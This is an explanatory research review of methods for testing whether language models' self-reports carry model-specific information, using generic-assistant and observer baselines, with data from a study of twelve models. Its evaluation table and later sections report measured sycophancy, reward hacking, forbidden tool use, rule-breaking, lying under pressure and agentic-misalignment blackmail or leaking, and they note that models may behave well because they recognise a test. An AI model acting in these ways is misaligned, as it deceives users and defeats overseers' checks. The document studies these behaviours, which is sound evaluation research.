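# Third-person and generic-AI baselines for testing language model self-reports

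## Why a model's account of itself needs a comparison

A self-report is a language model's answer to a question about its own behaviour or states. Developers have a practical reason to want self-reports, since asking a model costs much less than running it through every situation it might meet, especially when those situations involve long tasks with tools. But an answer can be correct and still fit almost any chatbot, so researchers test whether it carries information about the particular model that gave it.

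One test in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) checks whether models can predict how they respond to pushback. A model answers a multiple-choice exam question correctly, and the user then insists that another option is right. The researchers ask the model in how many of 100 such exchanges it would change its answer. They also run the exchanges separately and count how often it does, which gives the measured behaviour. In an invented example where the model answers 5 and the count is 6, the self-report is accurate to within one percentage point. Real self-reports can also come fairly close. On this test, they averaged 8 percentage points below the measured rates.

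### Three ways of being right

The model may have privileged access, meaning that it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. For instance, the computation that produces an exam answer may contain a trace of how narrowly the chosen option beat the others. If that trace also shaped the model's forecast of whether it would back down, the forecast would depend on information that readers of its transcripts could not see.

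Another possibility is recitation, in which a model answers a question about itself from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The text that language models learn from now includes many descriptions of AI assistants. A model can learn from these that assistants mostly stand by correct answers, say the same of itself, and be right because it is a typical assistant. If it abandoned correct answers unusually easily, the same claim would be false. Recitation would also explain why, in Blandfort and Pawar's worked example, one model answered 0% both for "you" and for "a capable AI assistant".

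The model may instead infer the answer from evidence available to anyone. The conversation might include a record of earlier exchanges in which it did not change its answer. The exam questions are also evidence, since few assistants will change their answer to an easy sum. The model is reasoning well about its own case, but an outsider with the same record and questions could reach the same conclusion.

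Psychologists face the same three possibilities with people. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) use a song to illustrate the difference between access and inference. One person hears a song playing in their head, while another notices that they have been humming and infers the song from that. Both report the song correctly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a dispute among researchers over how much "introspection" should require beyond an advantage over outsiders, but a comparison is needed either way.

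### Why accuracy cannot separate them

Suppose the test covers 100 separate exchanges, and the model correctly predicts whether it will switch or hold in 70 of them. If it held its ground in 70 of the 100, predicting "hold" every time would also score 70, and that requires no insight. Even if switching and holding are equally common, so that a fixed guess scores only 50, the model could have reached 70 by any of the three routes. The invented scores below show what a comparison adds.

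| Number of correct predictions out of 100 | If the model recites | If it infers from its records | If it has privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The model, asked about a typical assistant | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| An outsider who reads the model's records | 70 | 70 | 60 |

A test without a baseline would report only the top row, which is the same in every column. The self-advantage is the accuracy of a model's predictions about itself (the top row) minus the accuracy of a baseline (a row beneath it), so it means little unless the baseline is named. In the middle column, the model beats its own answers about a typical assistant by 12 points, which rules out pure recitation, but a stranger with the same records does just as well as the model, which beats both baselines only in the last column.

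Two predictors that each get 70 out of 100 questions right may share as few as 40 correct answers, so equal scores do not prove that they reasoned alike. If a model only ties with the baseline, its score is no reason to believe that it has privileged access to itself, but it may still have some access that the questions did not test.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and correlation

Prompting and fine-tuning are two ways to give a model more information. A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents. Changing the prompt changes the information available for that answer but not the model itself. In fine-tuning, developers change an existing model by training it on further examples of inputs paired with the outputs they want. This training adjusts the model's internal numerical settings so that its outputs become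 more like the examples. A model can learn to predict its own behaviour by being fine-tuned on records of it. The fine-tuned model is strictly a different model from the one in the records, which matters when scoring its predictions.

Many tests ask for rates instead of yes-or-no forecasts. They divide a behaviour into conditions, a condition being one kind of situation within a test, and collect a predicted rate and a measured rate for each. In the pushback test a condition is an exam subject such as law or chemistry. The usual score is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of rates:

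$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured rate in condition $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted rate, and the bars mark averages over conditions. The score runs from −1 to +1. It is high when the predictions rise and fall with the behaviour, and near zero when the two have no linear relation.

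In an invented example, a model gives in to pushback 10% of the time in history, 20% in chemistry and 40% in law. Predictions of 0, 10 and 30 are all ten points too low but still give r = +1, because they match the differences between subjects exactly. Predictions of 30, 25 and 15 get the overall average right but give r = −1. A prediction of 0 for every subject has no defined correlation because it doesn't vary; Blandfort and Pawar score such answers as zero. So a model that truthfully reports "I rarely give in" can be close to right about its overall rate without indicating where it gives in, which is often what an evaluator most needs to know.

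### The baselines

Six comparisons recur in tests of this kind:

- Guessing the commonest answer means predicting whatever the model does most often, every time, without reading the question.
- A generic-subject question puts the same question to the same model about a typical or capable AI assistant in place of "you".
- A named-subject question puts it about a particular model by name, usually a different one.
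- The cross-model behaviour mean uses the average measured behaviour of other models as the prediction, and asks the tested model nothing.
- An outside observer, who may be a person or another model, predicts the tested model's behaviour from the evidence that the tested model had.
- A cross-trained model is a second model that researchers fine-tune on records of the first model's behaviour so that it can predict the first.

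The generic and named questions mainly test for recitation, while the observer and the cross-trained model test for inference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that the target and the cross-trained model learn from identical data about the target, so if the target has privileged access, it should still predict itself better. The other two baselines identify success that requires no self-report, either because the target usually behaves the same way or because most models share its behaviour.

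### The human precedent

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question about language models as an extension of an older one about whether people have access to their own inner states that an onlooker with the same behavioural data lacks. It calls the results for language models mixed. The best-known attempt to answer the older question with a control group is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977).

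In their word-list study, 81 psychology students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence a later answer. For example, learning "ocean-moon" should make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight nudges doubled the frequency of the target words, from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly whether the word pairs had played a part, about a third agreed, but not in any pattern that suggested awareness. For some target words, nobody reported an influence. For others, up to 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as the pairs were estimated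 to have influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson then described the study to people who had not taken part and asked them how likely each word pair was to bring out its target. These outsiders' guesses correlated positively with the students' own accounts of what had influenced them. But both the guesses and the accounts had a slightly negative correlation with the real effects, so the students did about as badly as the outsiders.

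Shared mistakes suggest a common source more strongly than shared correct answers do, because two people can reach the truth separately. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that the source was a set of ordinary theories about cause and effect, which people apply to themselves much as they would to anyone else. For example, people asked why they enjoyed a party say that they liked the guests. In Nisbett and Wilson's account, they reach this answer by considering why people in general enjoy parties, with at most a quick private check that their worst enemies were absent. For a language model, the corresponding set of theories would be its general picture of AI assistants.

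The same paper reports an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which raters' self-reports and observers' predictions also tied at the top of the scale. Women read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts about the applicant, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Afterwards, the women reported how much each fact had swayed each rating. Observers who saw only one-line summaries of the facts, not the file, predicted how much each fact would sway each rating.

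| Rating | Correlation of raters' reports with the true effects | Correlation of raters' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The raters were almost perfectly accurate about what affected their judgments of intelligence. The observers' predictions also correlated .98 with the true effects, since it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. Without the observers, the raters' accuracy would have looked like striking self-insight. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's report based on a general description of the situation.

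The experiment had a weakness that carries over to tests of language models. Each correlation covers only five facts, and the "true effects" are differences between group averages, because each rater saw only one version of the file. If one woman was unusually swayed by good looks and knew it, the averages would have hidden that. The design could show that the group's reports matched a general theory, but it couldn't detect whether a rater knew how she differed from the rest.

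Morris and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring each person separately. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes, or of films, that differed on nine attributes, and then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from each person's own choices. Observers saw all of one participant's choices and, unlike the participants, earned a bonus for accuracy. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was still higher for participants than for observers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people do not always tie with observers, but the gap does not prove direct access, because participants could draw on memories of earlier choices that the observers had never seen. Morris and colleagues think memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films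 were no more accurate. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (Morris, 2025) argues that people may miss some of their own mental processes only because their attention is elsewhere. On that view, the 1977 ties reflect what people report under ordinary conditions, not the limit of what they could report.

Nisbett and Wilson also suggested controls that need no second group of people. Earlier studies had asked clinicians and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to various indicators, and had found some agreement with the weights implied by their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson replied that the researchers should also have asked each stockbroker what weights the average stockbroker or a particular colleague used, and then checked whether his answers about himself predicted his decisions better than his answers about others did. They called these questions "causal theory controls", and they are essentially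 the generic-subject and named-subject questions. Research on language models has been slow to adopt them. Blandfort and Pawar point out that studies reporting that models' stated preferences predict their behaviour have lacked this kind of baseline, so the agreement they found could come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

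## Choosing and measuring a behaviour on which models differ

Suppose that every model gives in to pushback on 5% of history questions and 30% of law questions. A model with privileged access would predict 5% and 30%, but so would a model that recited an accurate description of AI assistants, so no baseline could be used to distinguish them. A test of self-reports therefore needs a behaviour on which models differ, and researchers need to measure how much they differ before they can interpret a tie with a baseline.

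### How alike models are

Behaviours on which models differ are harder to find than the number of competing developers suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random picking would give one third. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

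Agreement on this scale can hide self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's internal activity carries private information about whether it will answer a question correctly. The study. used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model as it processes a question, rather than self-reports. One probe read the target model and others read different models processing the same question, and each predicted whether the target would answer correctly.

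Over the full test sets, the target's own probe had little or no advantage over outside probes. But any two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe that predicted the other model's success was usually right about the target too. The researchers then scored the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On the factual questions, the target's own probe did better than the best outside probe, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe and a perfect score. On the mathematics questions, it still had no advantage.

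Selecting questions this way works against the outside probe, because any tendency to track the other model's success now counts as an error. This could explain some of the advantage on factual questions, but probably not all of it, since the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics.

### Nine behaviours and twelve models

Before interpreting any self-report, Blandfort and Pawar measured how much models differ, using nine behavioural evaluations, most adapted from public benchmarks.

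| Evaluation | Behaviour counted | One condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | Answering correctly | An exam subject |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | An exam subject |
| Reward hacking | Picking an answer the model believes wrong because it earns more points | An exam subject |
| DiscrimEval | Approving some applicants more readily than others, for loans, jobs or parole | A type of decision and a demographic group |
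| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | A task |
| τ² policy | Making a booking change that an airline's rules forbid | A customer's request |
| τ² transfer | Handing the same customer to a human agent | A customer's request |
| MASK | Asserting something the model disbelieves, under pressure | A topic and a style of pressure |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | A scenario with a particular goal and threat |

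The sycophancy evaluation applies the pushback test to 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used bank of multiple-choice exam questions. If a model gets 15 law questions right and then abandons three of those answers after pushback, its rate for law is 3/15, or 20%. The rate excludes questions the model first answers wrong, so it is based on fewer exchanges in subjects where the model is weak.

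The researchers queried twelve model entries from six labs between June and August 2026. Six were small or mid-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six came from three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each queried with reasoning switched off and with a low level of reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models.

Blandfort and Pawar then used fifteen methods to predict each model's rates. For some methods, they asked the model about itself, and for others they asked it about AI agents in general, giving it anything from a short description of the situation to the exact test questions. The remaining methods did not query the model. A researcher who tries many wordings and reports the best one will overstate how well it works, so they divided the conditions of each evaluation except agentic misalignment into a tuning split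 and a frozen test split. In the exam-based evaluations, they chose each method's settings on 34 subjects, using only the six smaller models. They scored the other 23 subjects once, after writing down what they expected to find. For agentic misalignment, they ran every method with settings chosen on the other evaluations, as a check that tuning had not produced the results.

### Separating behaviour from sampling error

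A measured rate depends partly on chance. If a model's true rate of giving in is 10%, a sample of 20 exchanges has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so measurements of 5% and 15% would both be unsurprising. Because of this sampling error, even predictions that matched every true rate exactly would not correlate perfectly with the measured rates. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that such predictions could reach.

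Blandfort and Pawar estimate it by bootstrap, meaning that they simulate repeat measurements from the data they already have:

1. They measure each condition repeatedly, for example with 60 questions per subject for reward hacking and eight full conversations per airline request.
2. Treating the measured rates as the true ones, they simulate two fresh rounds of measurement with the same sample sizes.
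3. They correlate the two simulated rounds, repeat this 300 times and take the average, which is the reliability of the measurement.
4. The square root of the reliability is the noise ceiling.

In terms of variance, which measures how widely the rates spread across conditions, the calculation is

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad c=\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

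The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because both simulated rounds contain noise, but when a perfect prediction is compared with the measured rates, only the rates do. A reliability of 0.81 therefore gives a ceiling of 0.90.

This method probably sets the ceiling somewhat too high. Measured rates include sampling error, so they vary more than the true rates do. A condition with no misbehaviour in 20 runs also produces zeros in every simulated round, even though a true rate of several per cent could easily have produced no misbehaviour in those 20 runs.

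Blandfort and Pawar drop any combination of model and evaluation whose reliability is below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71. Below 0.5, sampling error accounts for more of the spread than real differences between conditions. They also drop combinations in which the behaviour never varies or fewer than three conditions are usable. These criteria depend only on measured behaviour, so they cannot favour one prediction method over another. They removed 15 of the 108 combinations, six of them for low reliability. Five of those six were in DiscrimEval, where the differences between demographic groups were often no larger than the measurement error.

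### How much of a behaviour is specific to one model

The researchers then compute the cross-model behaviour mean. When the target is GPT-5.5, they leave out its other reasoning setting because it is the same underlying model. The average only makes sense if every model faces the same situations, so they give every model the same tasks on PropensityBench, where long runs forced them to use a limited selection.

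On the test split, this average correlated with the target's behaviour at +0.53 across all evaluations, higher than any other method. Blandfort and Pawar do not treat it as a score that self-reports have to beat. It draws on real measurements from the very conditions it predicts, which a model answering questions about itself does not have. They use it to divide behaviour into a part that models share and a part that they don't. The self-specific share is the part of the reliably measured variation that other models' behaviour does not explain:

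$$\text{self-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the cross-model mean, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. A squared correlation is the fraction of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If $r_{\text{pool}}=0.60$ and $c=0.90$, the cross-model mean accounts for 0.36 of the variation in the model's measured rates, but only 0.81 of the total variation is reliable. Dividing 0.36 by 0.81 gives 0.44, which leaves a self-specific share of 0.56. Without the noise correction, the share would be 0.64, which wrongly includes some sampling error.

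| Evaluation | Conditions in the test split | Average correlation with the cross-model mean | Self-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 23 | +0.83 | about 0.04 |
| Reward hacking | 23 | +0.89 | about 0.10 |
| PropensityBench | 10 | +0.46 | 0.62 |
| τ² transfer | 7 | +0.38 | 0.69 |
| DiscrimEval | 33 | +0.31 | 0.76 |
| τ² policy | 7 | −0.09 | about 0.97 |

Models find the same exam subjects hard, so a tie between a model's self-report and a generic prediction of exam accuracy is almost no evidence about self-knowledge. A tie on τ² policy is much more informative, because models differ in where they break the airline's rules. Sycophancy and MASK fall between these two cases.

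The exact values are less reliable than the broad ordering. With only seven conditions, two unrelated sets of rates will correlate more strongly than 0.75 in either direction about one time in twenty. On the tuning split, the cross-model mean for τ² policy correlated at +0.32 with the targets' behaviour, not −0.09. Before the final test, Blandfort and Pawar correctly predicted that exam accuracy and reward hacking would have the two lowest shares. They also predicted that PropensityBench would be among the top two, but it came fourth.

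The share is also only an upper bound on what a model could know about itself, because a tendency can be stable and specific to one model without the model being able to report it. If the estimated ceiling is too high, the share also includes some sampling error.

The share also depends on which models are in the comparison pool. A pool that contains a close relative of the target will explain more of the target's behaviour and shrink the share, and relatives are not always easy to spot. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Averaging across the pool can inflate the share. If half the pool gives in mainly on law and half mainly on history, the average is nearly flat across the two subjects,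 and every model looks highly distinctive even though several others behave the same way.

### Behaviour that never happens

The other nine combinations that Blandfort and Pawar dropped showed floor effects, meaning the model's rate was zero in every test condition. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the agentic misalignment scenarios, with or without reasoning, and neither did GPT-5.4 nano. In PropensityBench, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in either setting, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning on never broke the airline's rules.

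If a model that never shows the behaviour says "I would never do that", the statement matches its record, but so does any baseline that predicts zero. The model's behaviour doesn't vary between conditions, so a better-informed predictor has no differences to predict and the correlation is undefined. Scoring these cases as failures would penalise a model for being safe, while scoring them as successes would reward a stock denial.

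A model that never shows a behaviour in testing may still have a low rate of it. The agentic misalignment test ran 24 conditions 20 times each, and 480 runs without the behaviour are still compatible with an average rate of about 0.6%. Blandfort and Pawar add that their controls cannot detect whether a model behaved well because it recognised the situation as a test.

Floor effects also change which models the results describe. The agentic misalignment results cover only the seven of twelve entries that sometimes misbehaved. To compare frontier models with smaller ones, the researchers relied instead on exam accuracy, sycophancy, reward hacking and DiscrimEval, which all use short text exchanges and showed enough variation at both sizes. Anyone planning a similar test can detect this problem with little effort by first running a few conditions on every model. Stronger pressure may produce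 some variation, but PropensityBench already escalates pressure through six tactics, and three of the twelve entries still never misbehaved.

### Choosing questions and outcomes

A lopsided behaviour causes a milder version of the same problem when models predict single answers rather than rates. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own responses, such as whether the next number they would give in a sequence was even. If a model produces even numbers 80% of the time, always predicting "even" would score 80%. They therefore count a model as failing unless it beats the score from always predicting the most common answer, and they chose questions that draw varied responses. Before any special training, the models scored about the same as this baseline. Tests that score correlations across conditions already rule out this strategy,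 because a constant prediction scores zero.

Binder and colleagues also set aside some behaviours because most models could not predict them better than the baseline. These included the name of the main character in a story the model would write, the length of its response and the sentiment of a film review. They reasoned that a model cannot show an advantage in predicting itself on behaviours that no model can predict. This selects behaviours by whether predictions succeed, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's filter selects them by whether the behaviour varies. The positive results in *Looking Inward* therefore apply to behaviours that models had already shown some ability to predict.

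Researchers can also select individual questions on which models differ. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) started with 1,048 sentence pairs to study grammar in 21 models. They kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because easy pairs on which every model gives the same answer reveal little about self-knowledge. Unlike the selection in *Masked by Consensus*, this one does not require the target to differ from the particular model it is compared with, so it does not especially disadvantage any single baseline.

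In a second experiment, Song and colleagues had models choose which of two words better continued a passage. On Wikipedia and news text, the models nearly always chose the original word, so knowing the right answer was enough to predict any model's choice. The researchers therefore added grammatical nonsense and strings of random words, with two candidate words of similar frequency, so that no correct answer would lead the models to agree. They found no sign of privileged access on these texts either.

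Asking a model to predict whether it will be correct raises another problem, because a model may know which option it will choose without knowing that the option is wrong. Binder and colleagues note that whether an answer is correct depends on a truth the model cannot directly access. Blandfort and Pawar therefore don't treat exam accuracy as a pure test of self-knowledge, and they sort all nine evaluations by how far the outcome depends on something beyond the model's own response. Whether a model makes a forbidden tool call depends only on its response. Sycophancy is a mixed case because the model itself changes its answer, but only exchanges that began with a correct answer count. A researcher can often avoid the problem by asking which option the model will choose, or whether it will change its answer, instead of whether it will be right.

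Models differ most on τ² policy, but it is also one of the hardest behaviours to forecast because the tasks are long. An airline conversation can run to 40 steps, and what the model does at the end depends partly on what the simulated customer said along the way. Even an item-informed prediction, made after seeing the exact test material, can use only the opening situation. A poor prediction may therefore reflect the length of the conversation more than a lack of self-knowledge. DiscrimEval avoids this problem because each outcome is a single yes-or-no decision, and its self-specific share is almost as high as that of τ² policy. However, sampling error left only seven of its twelve entries with rates reliable enough to score.

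## Asking the same question about "you" and about a typical AI assistant

Asking the same question about a typical AI assistant is the easiest check for recitation to run, since it needs no second model and no access to the internals of the model being tested. The result depends heavily on wording, because a researcher who changes the subject of a question can easily change several other things too.

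### Writing the pair

For the pushback test, a matched pair could read like this, adapted from the wordings that Blandfort and Pawar used:

- **Self-report:** "You answered a law question correctly, and the user then insisted on another option. Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?"
- **Generic-subject question:** "An AI assistant answered a law question correctly, and the user then insisted on another option. Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would a typical AI assistant change its answer?"

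Both end with the same request for a whole number from 0 to 100.

This pair gives the model only a description, so it has to imagine the exam questions and how hard the user pushes. A model that assumed gentler pushback than the test uses could describe itself accurately and still score badly. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also ran an item-informed pair, in which the model sees one actual exam question with its options and the user's objection, and makes a prediction for that item alone. They repeat this for 20 items in each condition and average the answers to get a predicted rate. In the generic version, the model sees the same material and predicts what capable AI agents in general would do.

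### What else changes with the subject

The generic question in their main study differed from the self-report question in more than its subject. It opened with a preamble, and it was about 100 capable AI agents facing one situation, while the self-report question was about one model facing 100 situations. The two questions therefore measured different quantities. Suppose half of all assistants always give in on law questions and the other half never do. Among 100 agents, 50 would give in, but no single assistant would have a rate of 50%. A model that answered both questions correctly would give different numbers, and not only because of self-knowledge.

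A scene told in the second person can instead make the two answers too similar. If the description says the user disagrees with "your" answer and only the last sentence mentions a typical assistant, the model may work out what it would do itself and give that as the typical assistant's answer.

The word "you" can also turn a request for a frequency into a request for a policy. Asked how often it would misuse a tool, a model may in effect reply "I would not", which becomes 0 in every condition. A question about assistants in general more often draws graded estimates. Since a constant prediction scores zero, the generic question can win on correlation partly because its answers vary. (Models also admit to less misbehaviour under "you", but a uniform shift in level leaves the correlation unchanged.)

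Grammatical person can affect a model's performance even when the model isn't asked to predict its own behavior. *CLASH* (2025) found that language models judging high-stakes dilemmas from several perspectives performed significantly worse when the dilemmas were framed in the first person rather than the third. A gap between a model's answers about "you" and about "an assistant" could therefore reflect how well it handles each kind of text.

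### Accuracy under the two questions

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates on the frozen test split of Blandfort and Pawar.

| Evaluation | Description only: "you" | Description only: generic | Exact items: "you" | Exact items: generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.43 | +0.40 |
| Sycophancy | +0.03 | +0.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 |
| Reward hacking | +0.02 | +0.25 | +0.29 | +0.38 |
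| DiscrimEval | −0.11 | +0.15 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| PropensityBench | 0.00 | +0.26 | +0.06 | +0.43 |
| τ² policy | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| τ² transfer | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| MASK | +0.08 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Agentic misalignment | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| **All combinations** | **+0.04** | **+0.16** | **+0.24** | **+0.28** |

When models saw only a description, their self-reports were almost useless for ranking conditions, and their generic answers did somewhat better. Both improved when the models saw the exact items. For the questions that included the items, the researchers subtracted the generic score from the self score for each combination of model and evaluation. The average difference, or self-advantage, was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03. Any extra self-knowledge brought out by asking about "you" therefore probably adds no more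 than about 0.03 to the correlation on average.

Asking about "you" gave no consistent advantage for individual models either. With the items shown, six of the twelve entries predicted their own behaviour better when asked about "you", and six when asked about agents in general. With only a description, every entry except Qwen3.7 Plus did better with the generic question.

PropensityBench differs most from the average. Most models said they would never use the forbidden tool in any condition, while their answers about AI agents in general varied and partly followed the real differences between tasks. MASK shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Both gaps also appeared on the tuning split, at −0.10 and −0.13.

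On each of the two airline evaluations, the correlation is 0.20 higher when the question is about "you" than when it is about a typical AI assistant. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because each correlation is computed from only seven conditions and the advantage was absent on the tuning split. The gap on τ² policy is the more suggestive of the two, since models have the least behaviour in common there. On the tuning split, the "you" question scored −0.01 and the generic question +0.06 on τ² policy, and the scores on τ² transfer were +0.22 and +0.25.

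The tie on DiscrimEval, at +0.26 for both questions, is harder to dismiss. Models differ a good deal on this dataset, so each had something distinctive to report about itself. Each also had a fair chance to report it, because the prompt showed the items, which contained everything that defined the case.

### Five versions of the wording

Since the published pair of prompts differed in several ways, Blandfort and Pawar ran a wording ablation, which changes one element of the prompt at a time. They wrote four versions, combining a final question about either "you" or a typical AI assistant with preceding text in either the second or third person, and added their published generic question as a fifth. The third-person descriptions kept the same facts in the same order, stayed within 15% of the original length, and contained no "you" before the final question. For the item-informed versions,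 they rewrote the question and the explanation of the test but left the exam items unchanged.

| Version | Description | Final question | Score, description only | Score, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Addressed to "you" | "You" | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| B | Addressed to "you" | A typical assistant | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| C | About an AI assistant | "You" | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| D | About an AI assistant | A typical assistant | +0.06 | +0.38 |
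| E | Addressed to "you", plus a preamble | 100 capable agents | +0.18 | +0.34 |

These scores come from the tuning split and the six smaller models, so they don't match the previous table. The description-only versions cover eight evaluations and the item-informed versions cover five.

Versions A and B differ only in the subject of the last question, and B's description-only score was 0.08 higher (interval 0.01 to 0.16). So changing the subject was enough to reproduce the generic question's advantage. The preamble and the 100 agents seem to have added nothing, since B and E scored almost the same, although the interval for that difference is fairly wide (−0.09 to +0.11).

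C and D give the only clean comparison, because neither addresses the model before the final question. The score was 0.01 higher when that question asked about "you", with an interval from −0.06 to +0.08. So when the description was about an assistant, asking about "you" made no clear difference to the score.

However, C and D were both poor predictors. Rewriting the description in the third person cut the generic question's score from +0.19 to +0.06, a drop well outside sampling error. The self question's score fell by only 0.04, which could be chance. Blandfort and Pawar call the rewrite "a worse prompt, not a purer one", and use the clean pair as evidence about the difference between subjects but not about how accurate either question can be. Even for the difference it is modest evidence, because two questions that predict almost nothing will score about the same whether or not the model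 has self-knowledge.

The drop from B to D has another possible explanation, which is less convenient for the generic baseline. When the scene addressed the model as "you", the model may have answered the question about a typical assistant by drawing on its own tendencies, and stopped doing so when the scene was about someone else. If so, A should have done best, since both its scene and its question refer to the model, but it did worse than B. However, many of A's answers were zeros, which could have hidden any information the model had about itself.

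The item-informed scores are better evidence. All five versions score between +0.32 and +0.38, and the interval for every comparison includes zero. The clean pair differs by −0.01 (−0.08 to +0.06), and both of its questions have some predictive value. Removing "you" from the explanation and the question did not clearly lower the scores, so the self question's accuracy does not seem to depend on addressing the model as "you".

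The ablation also shows the extent of the difference between policy and frequency. In the description-only test, 29% of the prediction sets from version A contained the same number for every condition, compared with 12% from B. In the clean pair, the figures were 35% for C and 17% for D. D was still no more accurate than C, so answers that vary across conditions do not guarantee a better ranking.

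For a new test, the A and B wordings are a sensible main pair because they differ in only a few words and keep the more effective description. Adding C and D takes little extra work and shows whether a gap depends on telling the scene to "you". Any instruction to answer honestly should go into every version or none. Blandfort and Pawar left theirs out throughout the ablation.

### Comparing the answers themselves

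Equal accuracy need not mean equal content, so Blandfort and Pawar also looked at where the two sets of answers differ. If a model gives in to pushback unusually often on law questions and knows it, its answer for law should rise when the subject changes from a typical assistant to "you". The test is a correlation across conditions:

$$\operatorname{corr}_i\,(s_i-g_i,\;\; y_i-m_i)$$

In condition $i$, $s_i$ is the model's answer about itself, $g_i$ is its answer about a typical assistant, $y_i$ is its measured rate, and $m_i$ is the mean behaviour across models. The difference $s_i - g_i$ is how much the model adjusts its answer when the question is about itself, and $y_i - m_i$ is how far its behaviour departs from the cross-model mean.

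In an invented example, other models give in 20% of the time in law, chemistry and history, while the tested model gives in 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. The tested model estimates 20% for a typical assistant in all three subjects, and 25%, 15% and 10% for itself. Its adjustments are therefore +5, −5 and −10 percentage points, while its real differences from the other models are +20, 0 and −10. The two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so the correlation is high even though the model understates its rate in law and chemistry.

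The correlations were close to zero. With descriptions only, they were −0.02 for A and B and +0.02 for C and D. With the exact items, they were −0.03 and +0.05, and even the largest of the four had an interval that included zero (−0.02 to +0.13). The one encouraging result was +0.22 for sycophancy, with the items shown and no "you" before the question. Under the same wording, the correlation for exam accuracy was −0.14, and a single correlation of +0.22 among several evaluations is weak support.

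This comparison is the most direct test of what "you" adds, but it can fail in two ways. When a model answers 0 to every question about itself, as often happened in the description-only versions, $s_i-g_i$ is the generic answer with its sign reversed, so the correlation reflects only the model's answers about assistants. And if the model uses information about itself to answer both questions, the subtraction removes the information the test is meant to detect.

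### What a tie leaves open

The self and generic answers agreed only partly. With the exact items shown, predictions for the same conditions correlated at +0.43 between A and B, and at +0.59 between C and D. Agreement on single items was lower for some behaviours, at about +0.2 for sycophancy and close to zero on PropensityBench for A and B. Changing the subject changed which situations the model rated as risky, but the new ranking was about as accurate as the old one. Blandfort and Pawar therefore treat the generic question as an equally accurate replacement for a self-report, not as the same answer with the bias removed. Averaging the two answers barely helped. On the tuning split, the averaged item-informed predictions scored +0.31, and the generic ones alone scored +0.30.

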